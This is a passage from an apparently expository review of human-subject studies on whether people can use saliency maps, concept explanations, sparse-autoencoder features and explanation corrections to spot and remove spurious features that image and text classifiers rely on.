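Müller's review of 68 studies supports the view that the usefulness of saliency maps depends heavily on the task. In 47 of the studies, saliency maps were compared with no explanation. Of these, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm, and 70% had at least one result showing no effect. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Benefits were most consistent when people had to detect a model's biases, and much less common when they had to classify the pictures themselves.

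Müller found reasons for caution even when people use saliency maps to look for biases. In one study, maps helped people confirm that a classifier relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for ruling this out. In another, a classifier could use either a picture or the caption printed on it, and people could not always tell from the maps which it used. Professional developers tended to stop looking once they had found one plausible problem in the maps, and to assume that whatever a map marked in a correctly classified picture was a relevant feature. That assumption is dangerous when the right and wrong features are completely correlated in the source pictures, because a classifier that uses the wrong feature still classifies all of them correctly.

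### Choosing between two models

People have done well at choosing between two classifiers when the explanations consisted of words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested text classifiers as well as their wolf classifier. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that they found the explanations helped people determine which classifier to trust, regardless of its accuracy on held-out data. Unlike a highlighted patch, a highlighted word shows what the classifier uses as well as where it is, so a reader who sees an irrelevant name highlighted knows at once what is wrong.

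*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested a similar choice with pictures and got a much less encouraging result. One model had learned to detect buses and trains, while the other had learned from mislabelled data and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Forty-three people with some machine learning experience each studied 32 example pictures with both models' predictions, then judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures.

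Without maps, people chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Grad-CAM made almost no difference. With SmoothGrad maps, accuracy was 80.0% when people saw the maps only with the examples and 48.9% when they also saw them with the questions. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the drop to 48.9% came close.

The researchers also drew "oracle" maps by simple rules. If a model detected a bus or train, its map marked a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if the picture contained no vehicle. If it detected nothing, the map marked some other object. If both models gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter map. Anyone who knew these rules could have answered every question correctly, but people who saw the maps throughout scored only 75.6%.

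Participants had to guess the rules, and their guesses varied widely. One concluded that a model was detecting "long horizontal smears". The oracle maps helped people describe the models. Of those who saw the maps, 42% mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 17% of those who saw no maps. But noticing this was evidently not enough to improve their choices about individual pictures.

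The study was small, with about six people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People also had to predict which model would be right about a given picture, which is harder than the task of an overseer who knows which feature they mean. Still, it is worrying that maps designed to reveal the answer helped so little.

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, also compared maps from two models. They trained a fair face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased models on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people then each made 32 comparisons between the models' maps.

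When the biased model's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, people favoured the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When the data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, the saliency maps led people to choose the biased model significantly more often than chance (58.1% of the time). People's confidence did not reliably track which model was fair.

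This bias was especially hard to see because a lack of side views in the training data has no location in a photograph, so no part of a saliency map would correspond to it. People would have had more to notice if the model had relied on a hat or a background.

### When the map is slightly wrong

Overseers usually can't check whether a saliency map describes the model correctly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much errors in the map matter by controlling them exactly. The researchers showed 200 people curves that a simulated classifier had sorted into two classes. They had added either a peak or a valley to one short stretch of each curve, and this alone determined the class. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so people needed the highlighting to find the right stretch.

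In one group, the highlighting covered the right stretch completely. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
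| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so highlighting that was 70% correct was almost useless. Reducing the overlap to 55% made little further difference. The results for the smallest shift were inconclusive.

In the group with perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 people were right about at least 16 of the 20 curves, while many of the others scored near chance. Only 12 of the 23 could correctly describe what the classifier used. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the two groups with the least accurate highlighting, about 40% agreed that they understood how the classifier worked.

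Curves are more abstract than photographs of familiar objects, so in that respect the experiment probably understates how well people would do with tanks or birds. But familiarity can also hide an error in the map. If a map wrongly highlights the reeds beside a bird, an overseer may conclude that the classifier uses the background. Baer and colleagues did not test a classifier that followed a spurious rule, and they leave to future work whether people notice flawed reasoning when a map shows it accurately.

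### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once we look at what people had to find and what they already knew.

Knowing the spurious signal helps most when a person is choosing which pictures to inspect. An engineer who has never heard of the tag has no reason to pick out tagged X-rays. The researchers in the Ribeiro and Colin studies didn't tell participants to look for snow, but they chose pictures that included huskies on snow and wolves without it. Those pictures gave participants much of the help that a warning would have given. Even without maps, people in Colin's study learned to predict the biased classifier's answers somewhat better than chance.

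The kind of feature matters at least as much. Snow, digits and text tags are visible, have edges and occupy their own area of the image. Blur covers the whole background, so viewers have nothing to recognise in the map, and even warning them did not make it detectable. Brightness is similar. The fox's ears pose a different problem, because the map can mark exactly the right place without showing which feature there the model is using.

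The tasks also differed between studies. Even partial understanding helps people predict what a classifier will do, as in Colin's study. To reject a model outright, as in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people must be sure that what they see is a fault. Comparing two models should be easier than rejecting one, since people need only see which is better. People did not find it easy in the two picture experiments that tried it, but in one the models differed in a way no map could show, and in the other people had to predict which model would be right.

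### What to expect from a question with two maps

Suppose a model has learned a tank rule and a rival rule, and shows the overseer one source photograph with a saliency map for each rule. This overseer has two advantages over the engineer with the X-rays. First, if the correlation is complete, every source photograph of a tank also contains the spurious feature, so the overseer can't inspect the wrong pictures. Second, the overseer doesn't need to know the spurious feature in advance, because they can compare both maps with the feature they want.

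The two maps may still look alike. The false-alarm measure of Adebayo and colleagues covers exactly this case. It takes the same tagged image and compares the map of a model that uses the tag with the map of one that does not. With SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.55 on hand X-rays and 0.64 on dog images. An overseer would probably often see the tag marked in both maps and might reject both models, or choose between them on an irrelevant detail.

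These figures may be too pessimistic. The index compares the maps as whole images, whereas a person might notice one telling difference. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test Grad-CAM, which worked best on Colin's biased classifier. With Grad-CAM maps, overseers should do well when the two features are easy to recognise and lie in different places, such as a bird and its background. If one classifier relies on tanks and the other on brightness, overseers may still choose correctly if the first map marks a tank and the second marks nothing in particular. When both features lie in the same place, such as a bird's colour and its shape, the maps can't separate them and overseers will do little better than guessing.

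A developer can detect some of these cases before asking the overseer. A program can measure how similar the two maps are over many source photographs and show the overseer only pairs that clearly differ. If no pairs do, it is better to ask about a disagreement example, provided the target data contain one. It also makes sense to use several photographs, since one map may mislead by chance, and to let the overseer answer that both maps look wrong.

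None of the experiments described here tests the two-map question directly. Lee and colleagues answered it themselves, for one image. Im and colleagues had people choose between models that had learned from different labels, so the models were not rival explanations of the same data. The study by Rodrigues and colleagues, which used faces, has a similar format, but its bias did not correspond to any location in the picture. A direct test would give people a goal, such as detecting waterbirds, and show them maps from two hypotheses that fit the same source labels. The two hypotheses would use features in different places in some pairs and in the same place in others, and in some pairs neither hypothesis would be right. The same people would also label an example on which the two hypotheses disagree, since a map is worth showing only if it works better than labeling such an example or if no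 such example exists.

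## Can people judge a feature shown as a concept?

A concept explanation can separate a bird's colour from its shape, which a saliency map cannot do. It presents the property itself, for instance as the words "yellow breast" or as a group of pictures of yellow-breasted birds. To judge the explanation well, the overseer has to understand what the concept covers, and the model has to use that concept.

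### Three ways to present a concept

A user can choose a concept in advance and measure whether the model's output depends on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method for this, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Adebayo and colleagues tested alongside saliency maps. TCAV can be used, for example, to find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

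1. The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. Thirty pictures from a search engine can be enough to define a concept.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer, meaning the list of numbers that the layer produces for each picture.
3. The program trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v, at right angles to the boundary between them, points towards "more striped".
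4. For each zebra picture x, the program calculates S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

If the layer produced only two numbers, the gradient ∇h might be (2, −1) and v might be (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a picture with S = 0.001 adds as much to it as one with S = 10. A high TCAV score therefore means that a small step towards the concept raises the output for most pictures, however slightly.

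Even a random collection of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

A direction can also represent more than the user intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction they had learned from photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes. Sorting images this way can help users discover what a set of examples has in common. But someone who defines "tank" with photographs taken in sunshine will probably get a direction that partly represents brightness, and a brightness classifier could then appear to depend on tanks.

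If nobody has a concept in mind, a program can instead look for pictures that activate the network in much the same way as a picture the network has just classified. These *concept images* should share the features the network uses and differ in other ways. For a tank detector, the program would find tanks in all weathers, and for a brightness detector, it would find sunny scenes with and without tanks. The data it searches must include tanks in dull weather and sunny scenes without tanks, since otherwise it would find sunlit tanks for both detectors.

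The remaining option is to attach a text label to a single unit inside the model. A *concept bottleneck model* is built with such units. It predicts a short list of named properties, such as "striped chest", then computes its answer from that list alone. For an ordinary model, a *sparse autoencoder* can extract units after training. This second network breaks the model's activations into many simpler features, which a person or a language model then labels.

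### A background that should not matter

An overseer looking at concept images has to notice what varies as well as what stays the same. If every image has the same background, the model may be relying on the background.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people rate a model lower for such repetition. Their 59 participants, recruited through a university, evaluated a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. On each of 128 trials, they saw a photograph with the AI's verdict and marked the verdict correct or incorrect. They then saw five concept images and rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

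The researchers either kept or varied each of four features in the concept images. Three are relevant to danger: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing. The background is irrelevant because all the photographs came from one railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially. All five images matched the classified photograph on a feature that was kept, but only two or three matched on one that was varied. An AI with a sound concept of danger would keep the first three features and vary the background.

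| Feature | Mean rating when kept | Mean rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the AI significantly higher when it kept a relevant feature, and distance had the largest effect. For the background, the average ratings did not differ significantly between keeping it and varying it. That average could have hidden two groups with opposite preferences, so the researchers counted the people whose own ratings for the two cases differed by at least 5 points. Of the 59 people, 40 showed no such difference, 14 preferred the background kept, and only 5 correctly preferred it varied.

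An instruction video had explained to the participants that concept images can be too similar to the classified picture, which raises doubts about whether the AI is robust enough to recognise other pictures. The video used the example of an AI that recognises dogs.

When the distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, even though an AI that keeps the background but not people's positions has learned a shortcut. This preference was clearest when direction varied too and only the action still matched. When the AI kept all three relevant features, participants didn't mind whether it kept the background as well.

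Müller and Klausing suspect that people replaced the hard question of what the AI had learned with the easier one of whether each feature matters for danger. People may therefore have ignored the background because it doesn't affect danger. More speculatively, they may have expected the images to work like a human explanation, in which a speaker often keeps irrelevant details constant to make the important difference stand out. In an earlier study by Müller, people also mistook useful variation for error. They rated an AI just as low when its concept images showed people doing various things on the tracks as when every image showed the same wrong action.

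These results are discouraging for having people audit a single model. But the participants rated an AI, and choosing between hypotheses may be easier. Suppose an overseer compares two sets of concept images, one that keeps the person's distance and varies the background, and one that does the reverse. The overseer can choose correctly without objecting to the repeated background, as long as they notice that the distance varies in the second set. On average, keeping the distance raised ratings by about 12 points and keeping the background raised them by about 1, so most people would probably choose the right set.

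People would find it much harder to choose between a rule that uses only distance and one that uses both distance and background. Both sets would keep the distance, and the participants showed no sign of preferring a varied background in that situation. Methods that train rival hypotheses sometimes produce such mixed rules.

The backgrounds in this experiment also repeated exactly, which made them easy to spot. A real model might return only rural scenes or only sunny ones, without repeating a picture. On the other hand, the participants were not railway or AI experts, who might have been more critical.

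### Deleting the features that should not count

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used human judgement to change a model, whereas the railway AI stayed the same after people rated it. In their method, SHIFT, a person reads through the features that a classifier uses and deletes those irrelevant to the task.

They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations x as

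x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b

where vᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as x has numbers. Even so, between 1% and 15% of the variation in x was left over, and a person reading the features would not see what the model does with that remainder.

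The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the labelled data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of a small language model, Pythia-70M, then applied SHIFT.

1. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set the feature to zero. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.
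2. They inspected each one by reading the passages that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer could be predicted from gender alone, so 50% means the answer no longer depends on gender.

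| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed with the help of gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Human judgement did as well on average as a program that picked the features using gender labels, and better on the worst group. After retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, even though no label had separated gender from profession. This is the clearest demonstration that someone can tell a model which feature they mean by judging concepts.

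This worked only because people could interpret the features. When Marks and colleagues tried the same thing with individual neurons, they could interpret essentially none and gave up. Deleting neurons also worked poorly. Removing the 55 selected using the balanced data raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%.

However, the judges were the researchers themselves, who had chosen the data and so knew that gender was the spurious feature. They did not report whether a second person would have deleted the same 55 features.

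The task may also have been too easy, because much of the judges' work amounted to recognising words like "she". A reply called *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports the effect of removing only the 10 irrelevant features found right after the step that turns each word into numbers. Profession accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy 72.3%, nearly as good as when all 55 were removed. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training gave 93.7% and 89.2%, without an autoencoder.

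One argument for SHIFT is that a person reading through the features could discover that gender was the problem, whereas nobody would think of deleting pronouns without already knowing that. But recognising a feature for "she" is very different from recognising one for flattery. The reply calls for tests on distinctions that matter more for safety, such as whether a reward model favours correct answers or merely sycophantic ones.

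People other than a method's inventors have also made this kind of choice. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants chose which concepts to prune from an image model after the correlations in its data had changed. Pruning the concepts they chose worked better than pruning at random and only slightly worse than retraining the model.

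### When the label is wrong

Deleting features by their labels depends on the labels being right. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows how a sensible-looking label can mislead.

The researchers trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and found that these often did worse than ordinary classifiers when the inputs changed, for instance when they translated the text. To find out whether spurious features were to blame, they took three tasks and had a language model describe the eight leading features for each. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, and no person judged them. The researchers then dropped features, starting with the least relevant, until only one was left.

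They measured the effect of pruning by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Pruning raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of input, so spurious features were not the main reason for the poor results.

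One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The feature that o1 ranked first had the description "mentions of living rooms", and its AUC on English sentences was 0.99. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature detected the English words and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The tank problem recurs in the label, because "mentions of living rooms" and "the English words for living room" fit the same English examples, and the language model that wrote the description picked the broader reading. An overseer would have approved the feature without hesitation. Deleting irrelevant features cannot fix a relevant one that is narrower than its label.

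Other labels were wrong. One feature picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An overseer who wanted a classifier for Italy would have rejected the feature because of its label.

Reading features did sometimes reveal a flaw in a dataset. In a task of telling human writing from a chatbot's, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the most useful features responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They found that the chatbot's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. They could have found this without an autoencoder, since an ordinary classifier for the same task also responded most strongly to punctuation.

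### Correcting a named concept

Concept bottleneck models avoid after-the-fact labels because their developers train each unit to detect a named property. One part of the model, g, turns an input x into a list of concept values c. Another part, f, turns that list into the answer, so that

y = f(g(x))

If the model fails to detect a sparrow's striped chest, a user can switch that concept on, and the model recomputes its answer from the corrected list. This changes the concept list for one picture but not the model's rule, because f gives each concept the same weight as before. Studies of such corrections therefore test whether people understand a named concept well enough to notice when the model gets it wrong, not whether they can tell a model which feature should count.

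The largest such study is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In it, 363 people sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items with one of four kinds of support. The model used six concepts for each task and was right about eight of the ten items.

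| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support helped, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, only the two kinds with concepts were significantly better than no support, although neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone.

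The two tasks differed more clearly when people changed concepts. On sparrows, people got 88% of the items right when they made a change and 79% when they didn't. On emails, they got 82% and 83% right. People changed 33% of the bird concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. This is probably because anyone can see whether a chest is striped, while people can disagree about whether an email shows "time pressure" or has an "operational tone".

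So people can recognise errors in a clear, visible concept, but even on the birds they left two thirds of the errors in place. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. The rest corrected only about half of the wrong bird concepts. Their accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the model's answer. The people who made changes may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out the others made no such difference on emails.

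Bogani and colleagues had also made the birds easier to judge. The dataset assigns concepts to whole species, so a sparrow photographed from behind may be labeled "striped chest" even though its chest isn't visible. The researchers checked the labels by hand and used only pictures that showed every concept.

Furby and colleagues found less benefit in two smaller experiments. In the first, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions with the help of a model whose concepts they could adjust. The seven who adjusted them were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. Only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis.

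In the second, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. The concepts described the cards, for example the total of the player's hand. The researchers used an accurate model and a less accurate one, and counted how often people chose the best move according to a standard strategy guide. The table covers the players who could adjust concepts.

| Model and explanation | Players who adjusted concepts | Players who did not |
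|---|---|---|
| Accurate, concepts | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Accurate, concepts and saliency maps | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Less accurate, concepts | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Less accurate, concepts and saliency maps | 86.6% | 83.5% |

Adjusting concepts was associated with better play only for the less accurate model, and the overall difference was not significant. But players agreed with the model more often on moves for which they had adjusted a concept (86.7%) than on other moves (77.1%). Furby and colleagues conclude that interaction can lead people to trust a model too much. Merely seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the other, a significant improvement overall.

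Adjustments often made the list of concepts more accurate without improving the model's decision. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weighted the concepts differently than people did. An overseer would need to know the model's weights, since a list of the concepts present in a picture does not show which of them decided the answer. Bogani and colleagues built a model in which each concept has a single weight that a developer could display. Neither group asked people to look at the weights and decide which concepts should count, though that would be the closest test of the overseer's task.

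### Suspected shortcuts in words

Some newer tools describe a model's suspected shortcuts in plain language, so a person only has to read a list or short report. Their developers have tested them thoroughly on models but hardly at all on people.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) built *DEXTER*, which needs no dataset. It adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that a classifier responds to strongly. A language model then captions 50 of these pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to be using. The researchers used DEXTER to examine the "dog sled" category of a well-known classifier, and none of the category's five most important features included a sled.

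To test the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Some learned from balanced data, and others from data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. Participants rated the reports on these classifiers 4.0 out of 5 on average for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. But the researchers had told them beforehand how the training data were biased, so the ratings don't show whether a reader who didn't know about the bias would have learned of it from the reports, or would have accepted a wrong report just as readily.

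In another test, 100 crowd workers compared DEXTER's pictures with those of an earlier method and with maps of the regions that the classifier used. They more often judged that DEXTER's pictures matched in meaning and context, while the earlier method's pictures matched better in shape, texture and colour. The test measured resemblance, so it doesn't show whether anyone could recognise a spurious feature.

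Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) check more carefully that a named shortcut is real. In *UNMASK*, a language model proposes patterns in a text, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. A program keeps only the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning. If the classifier's answer changes, the classifier was using the pattern.

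This last check matters because a pattern can be strong in the data without the model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The language model BERT used nine of them and its successor RoBERTa used six. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold, but neither model used it. A pattern written as code also has an exact meaning, so it cannot turn out narrower than its label, as "mentions of living rooms" did.

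Before UNMASK rewrites any examples, it checks how the classifier treats texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the pattern always appears with the same label, there are no such texts, so UNMASK can't do this check.

For the human part of the evaluation, reviewers checked 100 rewritten examples and found that 94 had kept their correct label. A language model was told to propose patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, so the model, not a person, decided which patterns were spurious.

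A language model can't always tell which features should count. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of UNMASK to a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, the strongest pattern in the safety questions was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. If people wanted the chatbot to refuse those requests, refusal is the intended feature and the apology is incidental. A program can measure the pattern, but only someone who knows the purpose of the preferences can tell which part of it should count.

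Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) leave that judgement to a person in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. Their program finds the moments in a recording that drive a classifier's answer, has six audio models describe them, and keeps the descriptions on which at least three models agree. The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound regularly accompanied another, and four of these classifiers learned a shortcut. The program correctly named the shortcut in three of the four, such as "laughter" in a classifier for applause.

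The fourth classifier used wind to detect birds, and the program labeled the wind "continuous sound". The researchers suggest that a user could listen to the clips to find out what this label means, which seems reasonable, but they did not test it with listeners. Some other labels would have misled a listener, such as "explosion" for part of the applause.

### Does a name help more than pictures?

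Names have a clear advantage over pictures because a name picks out one of the several descriptions that a set of pictures usually fits. When Tamkin, Handa and colleagues named the relevant feature in their ambiguous sentences, people stopped making mistakes on almost all of the features. Names also seem to make it easier to object to a model. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, only people who had both a warning and TCAV's scores rejected the spurious model.

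Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast using data for which they knew how much a network relied on each feature. TCAV's scores closely matched that reliance, while saliency maps failed to show it to people. But this compares TCAV's scores with people's reading of saliency maps, so it doesn't show how well people would have used the scores.

It is hard to tell when a feature's name is wrong. An overseer shown only pictures of sunny tanks may notice that the rule is unclear, but one shown the label "tank" would not, even if the unit responds to sunshine. A name also helps less when it is vague, as with "continuous sound", or when people disagree about what it covers, as with the tone of an email.

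None of these experiments showed the same concept to one group as a name and to another as pictures, then asked both whether the model should use it. Until someone does that, it seems safest to show both and to choose pictures that test the name. A program could search for inputs that fit the name but do not activate the unit, or that activate the unit but do not fit the name. For the living-room feature, it would find French sentences about living rooms. An overseer who saw those next to the label would know that the model had learned something narrower than they meant.

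## Asking people to correct reasons or compare behaviour

An overseer who sees that a model has used the wrong feature can mark what it should have ignored, which gives the model something to learn from even if none of its hypotheses was right. With a robot, the right feature may be a distance or an angle that nobody can circle in a picture, but the overseer can still watch two movements and pick the better one. Both methods get more information from the overseer than a choice between finished hypotheses does, but they also depend more on how the model interprets the answer.

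### How a correction changes the model

In *explanatory interactive learning*, the model picks some inputs and shows a person its prediction for each, along with the reason, usually a highlighted region. The person accepts the reason or corrects it, for instance by marking a part of an X-ray that the model should not use. A program then updates the model with the corrections, and the process repeats.

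Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a well-known way to do the update. Each training picture n gets a mask A, in which Aₙd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

Σₙ CE(n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σd ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here CE(n) is the usual penalty for mislabelling picture n, ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to label k, and the last term keeps the network's weights w small. The middle term is new. Like a gradient map, it measures how much the predictions would change if a pixel changed slightly, but it penalizes that sensitivity only at the marked pixels.

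The penalty applies only to the pixels marked as wrong, because nobody knows how large the gradient should be in the right places. A network that relies on the tank can still have a small gradient there if it already predicts the answer with high confidence. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because people's masks may be imprecise.

They tested the method on images of five pixels by five, in which two rules each separated the classes perfectly. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. Over a wide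 range of intermediate settings, the network learned a mixture of the two rules.

A mask can therefore settle which feature a person means, even when no number of source labels could. The same penalty can also be used to generate rival hypotheses before anyone is asked. A program marks the pixels that the first network relied on most, trains a second network to avoid them, and repeats the process. On the tiny images, the second network found the top-row rule, and the third, trained to avoid both rules, did no better than guessing. Unlike DivDis and D-BAT, this procedure needs no target data.

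However, this works only if the features occupy different pixels. Marking the sky in the tank photographs does not stop the network from judging brightness by the ground. Even if someone marks everything except the tank, the network can still use the brightness of the tank itself.

A more realistic test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on test images when there were no squares. Ross and colleagues report that penalizing the explanations overcame the problem. But they knew where each square was because they had added it, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would have marked the squares.

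### How accurately people correct a reason

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) measured this in two experiments with 713 people. Each person saw heavily blurred photographs, each with one face. A box on each photograph supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face, though there was no classifier. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers scored each answer by how much of the true face area the final box covered.

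| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Easy photographs | 88% | 89% |
| Difficult photographs | 62% | 66% |
| Box already in the right place | 80% | 84% |
| Box in the wrong place | 69% | 69% |

The 69% matters most for repairing a model, because it comes from the cases in which the model needs correcting. It is fairly good given the blur and the time limit, but nearly a third of the face typically lay outside the corrected box. The study had no classifier to retrain, so it can't show whether corrections of this quality would have been good enough.

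The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the order of the photographs affected the answers, which psychologists call an *order effect*. Two earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it. But those participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct anything. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) let people make corrections over several sessions and found no order effect, although correcting the model lowered people's trust in it. They relied on what people said about their trust and did not look for order effects within a session.

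In the first experiment of Pesenti and colleagues, every participant saw 40 photographs, and the model's box was right on 24 of them. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. Average accuracy was 75% or 76% in all three groups. The order of the errors had a clear effect only on difficult photographs with a wrong box. For people who had seen most of the errors early, 19% of the final box overlapped with the model's, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

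Even that small difference is overstated, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would still have scored 12.5%. The model's suggestion therefore biased people only slightly towards the wrong place, and somewhat less if they had learned early on to doubt it.

In the second experiment, people corrected 40 photographs, waited while the classifier was supposedly updated, and then corrected 40 more. In the first session, the box was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. This made no difference to how much people agreed with the model in the second session, and accuracy was 78% in every group. People seem to judge a model afresh when they believe it has changed.

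This is reassuring about a model that shows its most doubtful cases first and so makes many of its errors early. But the researchers told participants that the classifier was meant to find a human face and that the box should contain only the face, so participants had to recognize a feature that had already been chosen. If the researchers had only asked them to mark whatever the classifier should use to detect people, some might have included the hair or shoulders, and the box could not have been resized to fit them. The study shows that people can find a known feature in a bad picture, but not that they can decide which feature counts.

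### Whether corrections repair the model

Even a perfect correction helps only if the update works. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several repair methods on scarce data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time in one or both classes. The rarest combinations of label and spurious feature had only eight training images and two validation images each.

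They did not test the loss of Ross and colleagues itself, but they did test a close relative called RR-ClArC. It penalizes a direction inside the network instead of a set of pixels. As in TCAV, a program finds the direction v that separates images with the spurious feature from images without it. It then retrains the network with the added penalty

(∇h · v)²

where ∇h is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its internal features. This can discourage the use of a colour cast or a brighter background, neither of which anyone could box in. But someone has to say which images contain the spurious feature.

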